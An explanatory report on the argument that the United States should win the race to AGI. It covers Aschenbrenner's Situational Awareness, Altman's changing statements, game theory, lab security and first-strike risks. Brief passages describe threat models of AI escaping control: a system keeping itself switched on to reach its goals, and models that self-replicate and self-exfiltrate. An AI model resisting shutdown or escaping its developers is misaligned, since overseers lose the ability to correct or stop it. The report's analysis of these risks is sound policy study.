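# Winning the AGI race as a remedy for catastrophic AI risk

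## What the argument claims and where it came from

The racing view holds that a country, usually the United States, should try to build the most advanced artificial intelligence before its rivals do. Many people hold it for reasons of trade and military power. This report covers the version held by people who also think the technology could kill or permanently subjugate humanity, and who see an early victory for the United States and its allies as the best protection against that. Its best-known advocates are Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former researcher at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT; Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive; and Dario Amodei, who runs its rival Anthropic. The US government has made winning the race its official goal. Critics reply that the race is a large part of the danger, and that people who announce a race help to start one. Several of the advocates changed what they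 say during 2026, so their statements from 2024 are an unreliable guide to their current views.

Sam Altman's record shows how odd this combination of beliefs can look. In February 2015, ten months before OpenAI was founded, Altman was running the start-up investor Y Combinator and published two essays, which *Sam Altman's 2015 blog posts Machine Intelligence* reproduces in full. He called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He thought an engineered virus was more likely to happen but less likely to kill everyone. A good outcome was possible, he wrote, but "not the default case", and governments should regulate, starting with the American government. Ten years later, in *Testimony of Sam Altman*, Altman (2025) told a Senate hearing titled "Winning the AI Race" that the United States must lead and that American-led AI must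 prevail over an authoritarian version. He spent a few lines of that testimony on the risks, and now expected the good to outweigh the bad "by orders of magnitude".

Altman's statements in autumn 2026 indicate that he was still worried about the risks of AI. "We are just sailing in unknown waters," he told Allen (2026), in *Axios interview*. In another September interview, reported by Ma (2026), in *Trump and Xi Jinping would both win the Nobel Peace Prize*, he argued that neither the United States nor China should risk losing control of AI in order to beat the other. Yet in October he still wanted America to have the world's most powerful models, according to the condensed Chinese translation of a Politico interview in 虎嗅网's *Sam Altman专访：我希望美国领先，但反对只有美国人受益* (2026). Umoh, in *AI leaders are warning the race is dangerous*, describes the heads of the leading companies generally as fearing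 a race they are trying to win.

### The terms of the dispute

People in this debate define artificial general intelligence (AGI) differently. OpenAI's 2018 Charter defined it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Altman told the Senate in 2025 that the term is weakly defined and offered a looser definition, a system that can tackle increasingly complex problems at human level in many fields. In *Against racing to AGI*, the philosophers Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) use a much stricter definition, under which AGI must be at least as good as the most competent humans in every cognitive domain.

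Whether the race is already over depends on how AGI is defined. When OpenAI released its GPT-6 Astra model in September 2026, its co-founder Greg Brockman welcomed people to "the AGI era". In the interview published in Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026), Altman accepted a definition close to the Charter's but thought that arguing over the exact line distracts from how capable the models have become. From here on, AGI means AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work.

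Superintelligence goes beyond that. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* Altman recommended in the 2015 essays, defines it as an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest", as quoted in The Independent's *What is superintelligence?*. In late September 2026 an executive order renamed artificial intelligence "superintelligence" for official purposes, so in federal documents since then the word can mean any AI. Altman discussed the change with Politico in an interview that ИноСМИ translated as *"Потеря контроля". Глава OpenAI признал* (2026).

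Alignment means making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers or users intend. Loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer correct or stop the system. In 2015, Altman described how a failure of alignment could lead to loss of control without any malice from the machine. Developers give a program something to optimise, and programs often optimise it in ways nobody predicted. A system that pursued most goals far enough could use resources that people are using, and staying switched on would help it achieve nearly all of them. Altman compared the result to people washing bacteria off their hands because the bacteria are in the way, not out of ill will.

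Even a perfectly aligned AI system could be dangerous, because it would do what its owner wants, and the owner may want to rule the world. Arguments about racing therefore keep moving between fear of the AI and fear of whoever controls it, and a remedy for one can fail to address the other.

A lead is the time a follower would need to reach the leader's present capability. People measure it in months or years because the racing view depends on how long the front-runner could pause to work on safety and still be ahead. A wide gap in test scores matters little for this purpose if a rival can close it within a few months.

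### The premises

Set out in order, the argument has five premises and a conclusion.

1. **Superintelligence is coming**, and soon enough that governments must plan for it. Many critics grant this. For the reasons behind the forecast, see *Aschenbrenner's case that a large lead makes safety possible*.
2. **It could be catastrophic**, through loss of control, through misuse by criminals or terrorists, or through a tyranny that nobody can overthrow. See *The critics' case that winning does not protect the winner*, which asks who would suffer from each.
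3. **Others will build it whatever we do.** See *Is China racing to superintelligence, and how far behind is it?*, *The critics' case that talk of a race creates the race* and *Could rivals agree to slow down instead?*
4. **Whoever gets there first shapes what happens next.** See *Would the first to superintelligence gain decisive power?*
5. **A democratic leader would be safer than an authoritarian one.** See *Does a lead get spent on safety?* and *Would an American victory keep power in democratic hands?*
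6. **Therefore the United States and its allies should win.** See *What the evidence supports and what would settle the dispute*.

The fourth premise has a weak form and a strong form. In the weak form, the first country to build AGI sets technical standards and earns a great deal of money. In the strong form, it gains a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to overpower every rival, including nuclear-armed ones. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum base their version of the racing view on the strong form. They reason that losing the race would be far less frightening if the winner gained no such advantage, since the other countries could resist it together and eventually catch up.

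The argument as made in Washington relies heavily on the third premise. "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September 2026 (quoted in Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026, *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race*). Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum show how such a belief leads to the conclusion by treating the race as a prisoner's dilemma, a standard puzzle in game theory. Two countries each choose whether to race. Each scores 3 if both hold back and 2 if both race. If only one races, it scores 4 and the other scores 0. A country therefore scores higher by racing whatever its rival does, getting 4 rather than 3 if the rival holds back and 2 rather than 0 if the rival races. So both race and score 2, although each would have scored 3 if both had held back.

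Only the order of those numbers matters, and the two philosophers go on to attack that order. A government that expected an all-out race to end in loss of control would have no reason to rank such a race above coming second. A government that preferred mutual restraint to winning alone would not face this dilemma, but would instead have to judge whether it could trust the other side.

The fifth premise has a gap. Coming first directly addresses the fear that a dictatorship will own superintelligence, but it addresses loss of control only indirectly, if at all, because an American system that ignores its operators is no safer than a Chinese one. Defenders of racing therefore need a reason to expect that the winner will also be the more careful builder. One common reason is that a country well ahead can slow down near the end without being overtaken. Another is that safety research depends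 on having the most advanced systems to study, so slowing AI down would slow the safety work as well. OpenAI wrote in *Planning for AGI and beyond* that its best safety work had come from working with its most capable models. The company added in the same passage that safety progress must speed up relative to capability progress, which a race does nothing to guarantee.

### Accelerationists and advocates of restraint

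Two other camps are easy to confuse with the racing view, partly because each shares half of it.

Accelerationists want AI as fast as possible and deny the second premise, at least about loss of control. They often want America to win too. In a 2023 essay that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum quote, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen wrote that "the single greatest risk of AI is that China wins global AI dominance". He and Aschenbrenner might agree on export controls or power stations, but Andreessen thinks the fear of machines wiping out humanity is a mistake. By October 2026 this difference had become an open quarrel. Politico's interviewer told Altman that many accelerationists felt betrayed by OpenAI's calls for regulation and thought the company was moving closer to Anthropic. Altman replied that OpenAI and Anthropic remained far apart, and that society should tolerate limited harms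 in exchange for wide access to AI but should never accept a risk of catastrophe.

Advocates of restraint accept that the danger is real but reject the race. Some want to halt the most advanced development. Others, including Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, favour international agreements, perhaps backed by carefully designed deterrence. A few have left their jobs over the issue. Jacob Coxon, a former OpenAI researcher, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and accused the two companies of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, does not fit neatly into either camp. Curi and colleagues report that he agreed with Coxon about the danger, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%, and conceded that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, but stayed at the company.

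The positions are easier to tell apart by what each would recommend if China gave up on advanced AI tomorrow, and everyone could verify it, than by their slogans. A consistent accelerationist would continue at full speed. Someone who raced only out of fear that a worse actor would win would now want to slow down. Advocates of restraint already wanted to slow down while China was still competing.

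Real people do not fit these categories neatly. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use a strict definition of racing, in which a racer's decisions about AI serve mainly to get there faster than others. This means avoiding limits on oneself while trying to hinder competitors. By that standard, Altman and Amodei no longer qualified as racers in September 2026, when both were asking for the whole industry to slow development of its most powerful models, although both still ran companies that were competing to build them.

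### From the atomic bomb to China

The model for this argument is the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the atomic bomb during the Second World War. In 1939 Albert Einstein, prompted by the physicist Leo Szilard, warned President Roosevelt that Germany might develop such a weapon, and fear of a Nazi bomb drew in scientists who would otherwise have refused to work on one. Critics of racing often point out that the German programme turned out to be far behind. Even so, in 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended pursuing AGI through a programme like the Manhattan Project.

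Altman had made a version of this argument nine years earlier, with Google in the place that China later took. On 25 May 2015, three months after the essays on machine intelligence, he wrote to Elon Musk that it was "almost definitely not" possible to stop humanity from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first, and perhaps Y Combinator should start "a Manhattan Project for AI" whose technology would belong to the world. The email, which appears in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, contains the third, fourth and fifth premises.

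OpenAI grew out of that exchange. Its founders distrusted Google's AI laboratory DeepMind and its head, Demis Hassabis. In an email among the court exhibits collected by The Tech Emails Files, the sender agreed with the recipient's worry that Hassabis "could create an AGI dictatorship". As a safeguard, Altman proposed to Musk in November 2015 a nonprofit whose bylaws would require the board's consent before anyone released technology that might endanger humanity, according to correspondence published by OpenAI. In July 2026, Musk told The Economist that the plan to offset Google's dominance may have had the opposite effect, as reported in The News International's *Elon Musk says OpenAI was meant to challenge Google, not dominate AI* (2026). OpenAI became a competitor, and some of its staff later left to found Anthropic, which also became one. Musk is hardly a neutral witness, since he now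 owns a rival of both, but the sequence of events is not in doubt.

OpenAI wrote in its 2018 Charter that it had to be at the cutting edge of AI capabilities, because policy work and safety advocacy alone would not be enough. It also wrote that it feared a late race "without time for adequate safety precautions". If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI promised to stop competing with that project and start helping it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years.

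Nobody had to say which projects would count as value-aligned, or who would calculate the odds. The promise covered only a rival that OpenAI trusted. OpenAI could keep it and still race as fast as possible against a government it considered hostile, so the promise never conflicted with the later case for beating China. In April 2026 Altman published a new set of principles, *Our principles*, without the promise. Euronews (2026) took the omission to mean that OpenAI would no longer step aside. In place of the promise, Altman (2026) writes that he expects periods in which OpenAI will need to work with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further. This is broader than the old promise because it no longer depends on a rival being about to win, but it is also vaguer because it doesn't specify what would start such a period.

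Two public letters in 2023, neither of which mentioned China, brought the fear of catastrophe to a mass audience. In March the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks, asked every laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. Musk signed, along with many academics. In May the Center for AI Safety published a single sentence that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Altman, Amodei and Hassabis signed it, as did Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited scientists in the field. Unlike the March letter, the May statement contained no specific request, so the chief executives could sign it without changing what their companies did. That same month Altman suggested to Congress that an agency should license the most powerful models.

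A year later China was at the centre of the argument. In June 2024 Aschenbrenner published *Situational Awareness*, a book-length essay that presented the race for superintelligence as a matter of survival for the free world. In July Altman told Axios (2024) that the democratic world needed to win, while previewing a newspaper article that set democratic AI against authoritarian AI. The American lead was now something to defend, whereas in 2015 Altman had dismissed the worry that regulation would hand superintelligence to another country, saying that American companies had a "huge head start" that a little regulation was unlikely to overcome.

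## Aschenbrenner's case that a large lead makes safety possible

Leopold Aschenbrenner was an early member of OpenAI's Superalignment team, which studied how people might control AI systems much smarter than themselves. OpenAI fired him in April 2024. The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence* reports his account that he had asked outside experts to comment on a safety research document and that OpenAI regarded this as leaking sensitive information. On 4 June he published the 165-page *Situational Awareness*. He also launched an investment fund of the same name to bet on its forecasts.

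Aschenbrenner's fund held about $1.5 billion in October 2025, when *How a 23-year-old former OpenAI researcher turned a viral AI prophecy* (Goldman, 2025) described his influence in Silicon Valley and Washington. By the next summer it had reached $45 billion, according to Fortune (2026), through bets on data-centre companies and memory-chip makers. Aschenbrenner had borrowed three to four dollars for every dollar of capital. When some of those shares fell by about 30% in July 2026, the fund nearly collapsed and sold most of its listed shares to the hedge fund Citadel. It lost 65% in the third quarter but was still up 88.5% for the year to September, according to an investor letter described in *Aschenbrenner investor letter sees ‘full-on superintelligence in 2028’* (Dina, 2026). The fund's largest private holding was Anthropic, so Aschenbrenner has profited from one of the companies in the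 race he wants America to win. This gives him a financial stake in his forecasts, though it doesn't refute his argument.

Aschenbrenner calls his position "AGI realism". His closing chapter, *V. Parting Thoughts*, reduces it to three tenets: superintelligence is a matter of national security, America must lead, and "we need to not screw it up". He thinks people who want an indefinite pause ignore the threat from dictatorships. He is equally critical of accelerationists. He thinks they can deny the danger only because they expect nothing more than good chatbots.

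### From AI research to military dominance

The argument begins with AI doing AI research. In the chapter *II. From AGI to Superintelligence*, Aschenbrenner estimates that algorithms, the methods for training and running models, were becoming more efficient by about half an order of magnitude (roughly a factor of three) each year. At that rate, a result that needed 300 chips one year would need about 100 the next. Over ten years, the gains would compound to five orders of magnitude, or a factor of 100,000.

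A few hundred people at a leading laboratory were producing that progress. By about 2027, he estimates, the industry's chips could run the equivalent of 100 million human researchers. If they did ten years of work in one year, AI would improve about as much as it had between GPT-2 and GPT-4, which he compares with the difference between a preschooler and a bright high-school student. This time, the improvement would start from systems already as good as expert researchers. This process, which he calls an intelligence explosion, doesn't require robots or automated biology laboratories, because AI researchers work on computers.

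The weak point is that automated researchers would need chips to test their ideas, and the supply of chips would not grow a millionfold along with the number of researchers. Aschenbrenner considers this the most important bottleneck, so he claims only a tenfold speed-up from roughly a million times more research effort. The automated researchers could use fewer chips by testing ideas on small models, choosing experiments better and catching bugs before running anything. Colleagues told him that such care could cut the computing power needed for most projects by a factor of three to ten. He also allows that the last tenth of a researcher's job might be hard to automate, which would delay the intelligence explosion by a couple of years.

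Aschenbrenner said the best counterargument he had heard came from a friend, James Bradbury, who asked why, if extra researchers speed up progress so much, the tens of thousands of academics already working on machine learning contribute little to progress at the leading laboratories. Kannegieter (2024) also challenged the assumptions behind the essay's claim that AGI could arrive by 2027.

Aschenbrenner then applies the same speed-up to weapons. In the chapter of *Situational Awareness* on rivalry with China, he uses the 1991 Gulf War as his example. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and ample time to dig in, but the American-led coalition destroyed it in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. He attributes the result to a technological lead of 20 to 30 years: guided munitions, early stealth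 aircraft, better sensors, and tank sights that worked at night and through dust.

He expects superintelligence to squeeze a century of military progress into less than a decade. At that rate each year brings at least ten years' worth of new weapons, so a country two or three years ahead would have the advantage that the coalition had over Iraq. That advantage depends heavily on whether factories could produce new weapons as fast as they are invented. He expects robots to build the factories, though he grants that unknown frictions could slow everything down.

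Unlike Iraq, China has nuclear weapons, but Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of a couple of years would overcome even those. Better sensors could find submarines and mobile missile launchers, swarms of tiny drones could sabotage them, and automated factories could produce thousands of interceptors for every incoming missile. If the intelligence explosion were fast enough, a lead of a few months might suffice, perhaps through hacking alone. This is the strong form of the fourth premise, and he supports it with plausible mechanisms rather than tests. *Would the first to superintelligence gain decisive power?* examines those mechanisms.

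### How China could catch up

In 2024 many people in Washington and San Francisco assumed that export controls had left China unable to compete in the AGI race. Aschenbrenner thought China could still compete by building and stealing what it needed.

China had shown that it could make chips with a 7-nanometre process, the same generation used to make Nvidia's A100, a processor that had been widely used in American laboratories. Huawei's version gave perhaps a third to a half as much performance for the money as an equivalent Nvidia chip. Aschenbrenner did not think the cost would stop China. By his figures, making a processor, including its memory and packaging, accounts for less than 20% of what Nvidia charges for it, and processors make up 50% to 60% of the cost of a data centre. Manufacturing is therefore at most about 12% of the total, and tripling it would make the data centre less than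 a quarter more expensive. Older chips also use more electricity, but he thought China had the advantage in electricity because it had added about as much generating capacity in a decade as the United States has altogether. The largest computing cluster he foresaw, costing a trillion dollars, would need 100 gigawatts.

Aschenbrenner considered algorithms America's strongest asset, and thought they might soon be worth as much as a cluster 10 or even 100 times larger. But a researcher could explain the essential ones in an hour-long phone call, and a thief could copy a finished model by copying its weights, the file of numbers that makes it up. In *Lock Down the Labs*, he describes laboratories where thousands of people had access to important secrets with hardly any background checks. Google DeepMind, which he thought might have the best security, rated itself at level 0 on a scale of 0 to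 4.

Aschenbrenner most feared the theft of an AI system able to do AI research. Even if China were years behind, it could steal that one file and begin its own intelligence explosion the same week. He thought China might then finish first because it might take fewer precautions.

This is why Aschenbrenner put security ahead of almost everything else. When companies objected that strict security would slow them down, he replied that a country working at 90% of full speed and keeping its secrets is better off than one working at full speed and losing them all to a rival. The 10% slowdown was only an illustration, and the real one may be much larger. According to the post *Implications of the AI Security Gap*, protection against state spies would probably slow research a lot, including safety research.

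Aschenbrenner fears that if China won, its rule could become permanent. Every past dictator has depended on soldiers and police who might refuse an order or join a coup. A ruler with superintelligence could replace them with machines built to obey, and use AI to watch every citizen and detect lies, which would remove the ordinary ways tyrannies end. Aschenbrenner says he doesn't know what the Chinese Communist Party intends, and that it might even behave responsibly abroad. He favours democracy because he is unsure which values are right and democracies can correct their mistakes, so his case doesn't depend on American values being the right ones. This is a good reason to fear any permanent ruler, including an American one, a problem discussed in *Would an American victory keep power in democratic hands?*

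### What a lead buys

Aschenbrenner's distinctive claim is that winning the AGI race by a wide margin is also the way to survive AGI.

Aschenbrenner (2024) sees two dangers that would exist even without China. Superintelligence would invent new means of mass killing, which he considers the greatest existential risk from AGI, and some might be cheap enough for terrorists. North Korea already has a biological weapons programme, and he suspects it is limited mainly by the skill of a small group of scientists. Humans might also lose control of the AI. He calls alignment a solvable problem but thinks things "could very easily go off the rails" during a fast intelligence explosion.

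Both dangers take time to address, and a close race leaves little of it. If each side believes that coming second by a few months means permanent defeat, neither will feel able to stop and investigate a worrying test result. A country well ahead can "cash in" part of its lead, as Aschenbrenner puts it, either by delaying the next system or by moving a large share of its chips from making AI more capable to making it safe. He gives the example of a six-month delay in the middle of the intelligence explosion, and elsewhere imagines officials arguing over a delay of three months.

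The sums are simple. If a rival keeps working while the leader stops, the leader's remaining lead is the original lead minus the delay.

| Lead at the start | After a 3-month delay | After a 6-month delay |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 21 months ahead | 18 months ahead |
| 1 year | 9 months ahead | 6 months ahead |
| 2 months | 1 month behind | 4 months behind |

A six-month delay would leave a country with a two-year lead still 18 months ahead, but it would put a country with a two-month lead four months behind. By Aschenbrenner's reasoning, four months might be enough to lose everything. A government with only a two-month lead would almost certainly press on, whatever its safety researchers told it. On this reasoning, every month of lead that America gains through export controls or better security is also a month it could spend on alignment.

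The leader can spend part of its lead on safety and stay ahead only under certain conditions. The rival must not steal what the leader has already built, since a theft would wipe out a lead of any length. The leader must know how far ahead it is, and intelligence about a secret foreign programme could easily be wrong by several months. Six months must also be enough time to make superintelligence safe. If that took 30 months, a country with a two-year lead would be six months behind by the time it finished.

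Aschenbrenner also recognised that America's lead over China is of little use for safety if American companies are racing one another. Suppose the best laboratory is two years ahead of China but two months ahead of an American competitor. After a six-month pause, it would still be 18 months ahead of China but four months behind that competitor. In the chapter *IV. The Project* he accepts that Western laboratories would have to coordinate to use any of the lead for safety, and he doubts that commercial firms would do so. Even with coordination, a lead makes caution possible but does not guarantee it. *Does a lead get spent on safety?* looks at what leaders have done with their leads.

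### The offer after victory

Aschenbrenner thinks a treaty with China to go slowly would fail because "breakout" is too easy, meaning that one party could secretly restart its programme and win before the other reacted.

He explains this by comparison with nuclear arms control. In the 1980s the United States and the Soviet Union cut their arsenals but kept thousands of warheads each. Secretly building a few hundred more would not have protected either country from retaliation, so neither had much to gain from cheating. A world with no nuclear weapons would be less stable, because the first country to build a handful would dominate the rest. He thinks a treaty to stop short of superintelligence would be unstable in the same way, because if a few months' lead is decisive, so are a few months of undetected cheating. He adds that a government alarmed enough to take the safety risk seriously would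 also understand how much power was at stake. The argument depends on cheating being quick and hard to detect, an assumption tested in *Could rivals agree to slow down instead?*

He proposes instead that the United States wait until it is clearly going to win decisively, then offer China and other adversaries a deal. The United States would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence and promise not to use it to attack them or to interfere in their affairs. In return, they would give up their own superintelligence projects, accept safety rules and restrict uses with military potential. He thinks they would agree because they would know they could not win.

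Aschenbrenner takes the model from nuclear history, when America helped other countries with civilian nuclear power in exchange for promises not to build bombs. The precedent fits poorly for the main adversary, which is the case that matters most. In 1946, when the United States was the only country with the bomb, it proposed putting atomic energy under international control. The Soviet Union refused and tested its own bomb three years later. The Non-Proliferation Treaty followed only in 1968, when there were already five nuclear powers. American leadership helped persuade smaller countries, but the Soviet Union never accepted terms from a position of certain defeat.

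A rival in that position might also attack. The deal becomes attractive to China only when it is convinced that America is about to win. At that point China's nuclear missiles would still work but, on Aschenbrenner's account, would soon be useless. Chinese leaders would have to choose between trusting an American promise that nobody could enforce afterwards and striking the data centres while they still could. A larger lead makes this worse in one respect, because the losing side has longer to see defeat coming while its weapons still work.

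In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner calls the early incentives for first strikes "tremendous". A footnote adds that there will be a limited window before somebody pulls irreversibly ahead, with "a big incentive to try to disable the enemy superintelligence clusters". He hopes the offer will head off a desperate attack, and he wants the government to defend the data centres. He also notes that forecasts for AGI and for a Chinese invasion of Taiwan were both converging on about 2027, and compares the situation with finding most of the world's uranium in Berlin in 1960. But he never shows why a government that expected to lose everything would rely on his promise rather than its missiles, and without that step his plan has no safe way to get from a large lead to a settlement.

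The same logic could tempt the leading country to strike first. A week or so after the essay appeared, the blog post *The AI guys meet national security* remarked that if the first country to reach superintelligence becomes immune to nuclear attack, that seems to justify a first strike to stop anyone else getting there. Its author also found it odd that someone who expected minds beyond human understanding should worry so much about China, when such minds would have no obvious reason to care about nationality. Aschenbrenner has to answer that alignment will succeed, since a system that nobody controls cannot enforce an American peace. The post's author thought superintelligence by 2030 very unlikely, but neither objection depends on that forecast.

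### The government project

Aschenbrenner did not expect start-ups to carry out this plan. He predicted that the United States would take charge of AGI through something like the Manhattan Project. He called this effort "The Project" and expected it to be under way by "late 26/27/28". The government would respond as it had to Covid in March 2020, late and then all at once. The leading laboratories would merge more or less voluntarily, Congress would provide trillions of dollars, and a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. He expected the intelligence explosion to have begun by 2028 or 2029 and superintelligence to exist by 2030.

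He presented this mainly as a forecast, but he also wanted it to happen. He argued that only a government could protect the weights from Chinese spies, and that a single American project could spend its lead on safety without worrying about a domestic competitor. He also thought it absurd to leave the most powerful weapon ever made under the command of a chief executive, who might be able to use it to overthrow the government. Courts, Congress and officers who refuse illegal orders have long restrained the American military, whereas the special governance arrangements of AI companies "collapsed the first time they were tested". He suggested that the Senate should confirm the project's senior officials. Britain, Japan, South Korea and the NATO countries would join as partners, adding further checks.

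Dubach, in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, points out that this proposal fits oddly with Aschenbrenner's declared faith in private enterprise, and calls it the largest peacetime nationalisation in American history. That description is slightly overstated, because Aschenbrenner said the arrangement need not be literal nationalisation and might resemble the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin. *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable* questions the forecast. It asks which difficult step in building AGI the United States could stop China from repeating, and argues that Aschenbrenner relies too heavily on the example of the atomic bomb, which is unlike most military technologies.

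Aschenbrenner wasn't confident that the government would do the job well, so he wanted it to start early. That would give the project the couple of years it would need to improve security and turn rival companies into one working laboratory.

### How the forecasts have held up

By December 2026 no such project had absorbed the leading laboratories. Anthropic had just moved in the opposite direction by selling shares to the public on 18 November, raising about $81.3 billion (黃, 2026, *季虧65%仍喊多 AI股神信件點名輸家*). The forecast has not yet failed, because its window runs to the end of 2028. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a study of how such a programme might work, credits Aschenbrenner's essay with bringing the idea into the mainstream. *How the US government took up the goal of winning* describes what Washington has done instead.

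In June 2024 Aschenbrenner predicted that American laboratories would leak key AGI breakthroughs to China within 12 to 24 months, a period that ended in June 2026. The prediction is hard to judge because successful spying seldom becomes public. *America's Superintelligence Project* concluded in 2025 that China had "almost certainly" penetrated every leading American laboratory. That fits his prediction, but spies can be inside a laboratory without obtaining its key breakthroughs. There is stronger evidence for his complaint that the laboratories' defences are weak. *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* put most of them at security level 2 or 3, but resisting the most capable states requires level 5. More than 50 people, including decision-makers from the laboratories, have been working through the SL5 Task Force on a plan to reach that level.

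On chips he was careful. He thought there was a reasonable chance that China could make 7-nanometre processors in large numbers within "a few years", and he called the quantity an open question. A few years have not quite passed. One of the facts behind his estimate has changed, because in 2024 Chinese chipmakers could still buy advanced foreign memory, and the United States restricted its export to China that December. How many chips China now makes, and how good its models are, belongs to *Is China racing to superintelligence, and how far behind is it?*

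His revenue forecast was more accurate. He expected AI to bring in more than $100 billion a year for large technology companies by about 2025 or 2026. By October 2026, Anthropic alone had annualized revenue of $81 billion, according to his investor letter, as reported by the Chinese news site ifeng in *AI股神”167页投资信引爆硅谷，马斯克亲自下场点评* (2026).

In the letter, dated 24 November 2026, he also brings his timetable forward and now expects full superintelligence in 2028, where the essay had said 2030. According to 凤凰网, he expects Claude, Anthropic's model, to automate half of the company's research and development by June 2027 and 95% by November, with AI researchers better than any human by the end of that year. He admits that the curve behind these dates is a hypothesis he did not fit to data. The details come from a copy circulating online. 黃 treats the copy as unconfirmed and reads it as giving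 a 50% chance of full automation in June 2027. The Economist's *Leopold Aschenbrenner’s letter is wacky—and important* (2026) says the letter shows how far Silicon Valley and Wall Street have drifted apart.

The new date is a problem for the original plan. *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* estimates that level 5 security could take five years of research and development. If so, a programme begun in the month Aschenbrenner published his essay would finish in mid-2029, after the arrival of the superintelligence it was supposed to protect.

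## Altman's case for democratic AI over authoritarian AI

Seven weeks after Aschenbrenner published *Situational Awareness*, Altman argued in the Washington Post for an American victory in AI. Both men feared the same adversary, but Aschenbrenner had written about weapons, stolen model weights and the months that a leader might spend on safety, while Altman wrote mostly about values. He thought the countries that lead in AI would spread their political values along with their software. This argument doesn't depend on an intelligence explosion, and OpenAI has used it to support requests on subjects as different as copyright and power stations.

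### Licences before leadership

On 16 May 2023, Altman asked a Senate judiciary subcommittee to regulate AI. His written statement, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* (Altman, 2023), said that OpenAI had spent more than six months testing and improving GPT-4 before releasing it, and that the benefits of its tools so far vastly outweighed the risks. He proposed that companies should have to get licences and pass tests before releasing powerful models, according to DW's *ChatGPT chief urges AI regulation in US Senate testimony*. SecurityWeek reported that he also wanted a new agency to block any model that could "self-replicate and self-exfiltrate into the wild". Such a model could copy itself onto computers that its developers don't control, so Altman was asking for protection against loss of control.

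Altman told the senators that the United States should "lead here and do things first" in regulating AI, but that the rules would have to become global to work.

In the same month Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, published a short post on governing superintelligence. They suggested an international authority modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear programmes. The authority would inspect the most advanced AI systems, require audits and restrict systems above a certain level of capability or computing power, according to the summary in Huxiu's *奥特曼内部讲话曝光* (2026). The Decoder's *OpenAI bosses share some thoughts on how to control a superintelligence* reports that they also wanted the public to decide democratically what limits such systems should have. In 2023 "democratic" referred to how people would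 decide what AI may do, but a year later Altman was using it mainly for the countries that build AI.

### "No third option"

In *Who will control the future of AI?*, a Washington Post op-ed published on 25 July 2024, Altman describes two possible futures. In one, the United States and its allies build AI that spreads its benefits and is open to many people. In the other, authoritarian governments and movements use AI to entrench and extend their power. "There is no third option," he writes. If authoritarians take the lead in AI, he expects them to force companies to hand over user data, invent new ways of spying on their own citizens and build cyberweapons for use against other countries. He says America is ahead but could easily lose its lead.

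Altman asks for four things:

- **Security.** Companies should protect model weights and training data from thieves, with the government's help.
- **Infrastructure.** America should build many more data centres and power plants, and train more engineers.
- **Commercial diplomacy.** Washington should clarify its export controls and its rules for foreign investment, and decide which chips, data and code may sit in data centres abroad. It should also make open-source models available to developers in friendly countries.
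- **Global norms.** Countries should agree on how to develop and deploy AI, with particular attention to safety and to poorer countries. Altman mentions a body like the IAEA, a network of national safety institutes, and an investment fund that would help countries buy computing power if they accepted democratic rules. Another possible model is ICANN, the nonprofit that coordinates internet addresses.

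The day before, he had told Allen that Washington wasn't taking the subject seriously enough, and that state governments should do more to provide power, water and data centres. OpenAI was also moving closer to the national security establishment. *Sam Altman issues call to arms to ensure ‘democratic AI’* (Ma, 2024) reports that the company had recently appointed Paul Nakasone, a retired general who used to run the National Security Agency, to its board's safety and security committee.

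The op-ed doesn't mention AGI, superintelligence or loss of control, although Altman had recently asked senators to stop AI systems from escaping. He compares AI with electricity and the internet, which enriched the countries that adopted them early but did not let any of them disarm the rest. The comparison supports only the weak form of the fourth premise, in which the leader gains money and influence.

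Altman brings up safety in his fourth proposal and again near the end, where he claims that the world cannot minimise AI's risks unless the democratic vision prevails, but he doesn't explain why. Aschenbrenner at least explains how a lead could help, which is that a country far enough ahead can stop and fix a problem without losing its lead. Altman asks for a lead without saying how long it should be or what America should do with it.

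Altman had discussed loss of control elsewhere, and a newspaper article has little room, but leaving it out affects his argument. His claim that there is "no third option" is false if an American system can escape its makers, if one American company could gain the power he fears dictators would have, or if rival governments could agree on limits. His own fourth proposal calls for a continuing dialogue with China, which would be pointless unless the two sides had some interests in common.

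### What OpenAI asked for

In February 2025 the White House invited suggestions for an AI Action Plan. Lehane (2025), OpenAI's vice president for global affairs, replied on 13 March that the American lead was "not wide and is narrowing". He inferred this from the success of R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. He thought R1 showed how close the competition had become, although he did not think it was better than the best American models.

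The submission gives the fullest definition of democratic AI in OpenAI's policy documents of that period. The definition has three elements: free and fair competition; freedom for developers and users to direct their tools, provided they follow common technical standards; and a bar on governments using AI to control their citizens or coerce other states. This bar would restrain the US government as well as China's. Competition is the definition's only check on a company that gains too much power.

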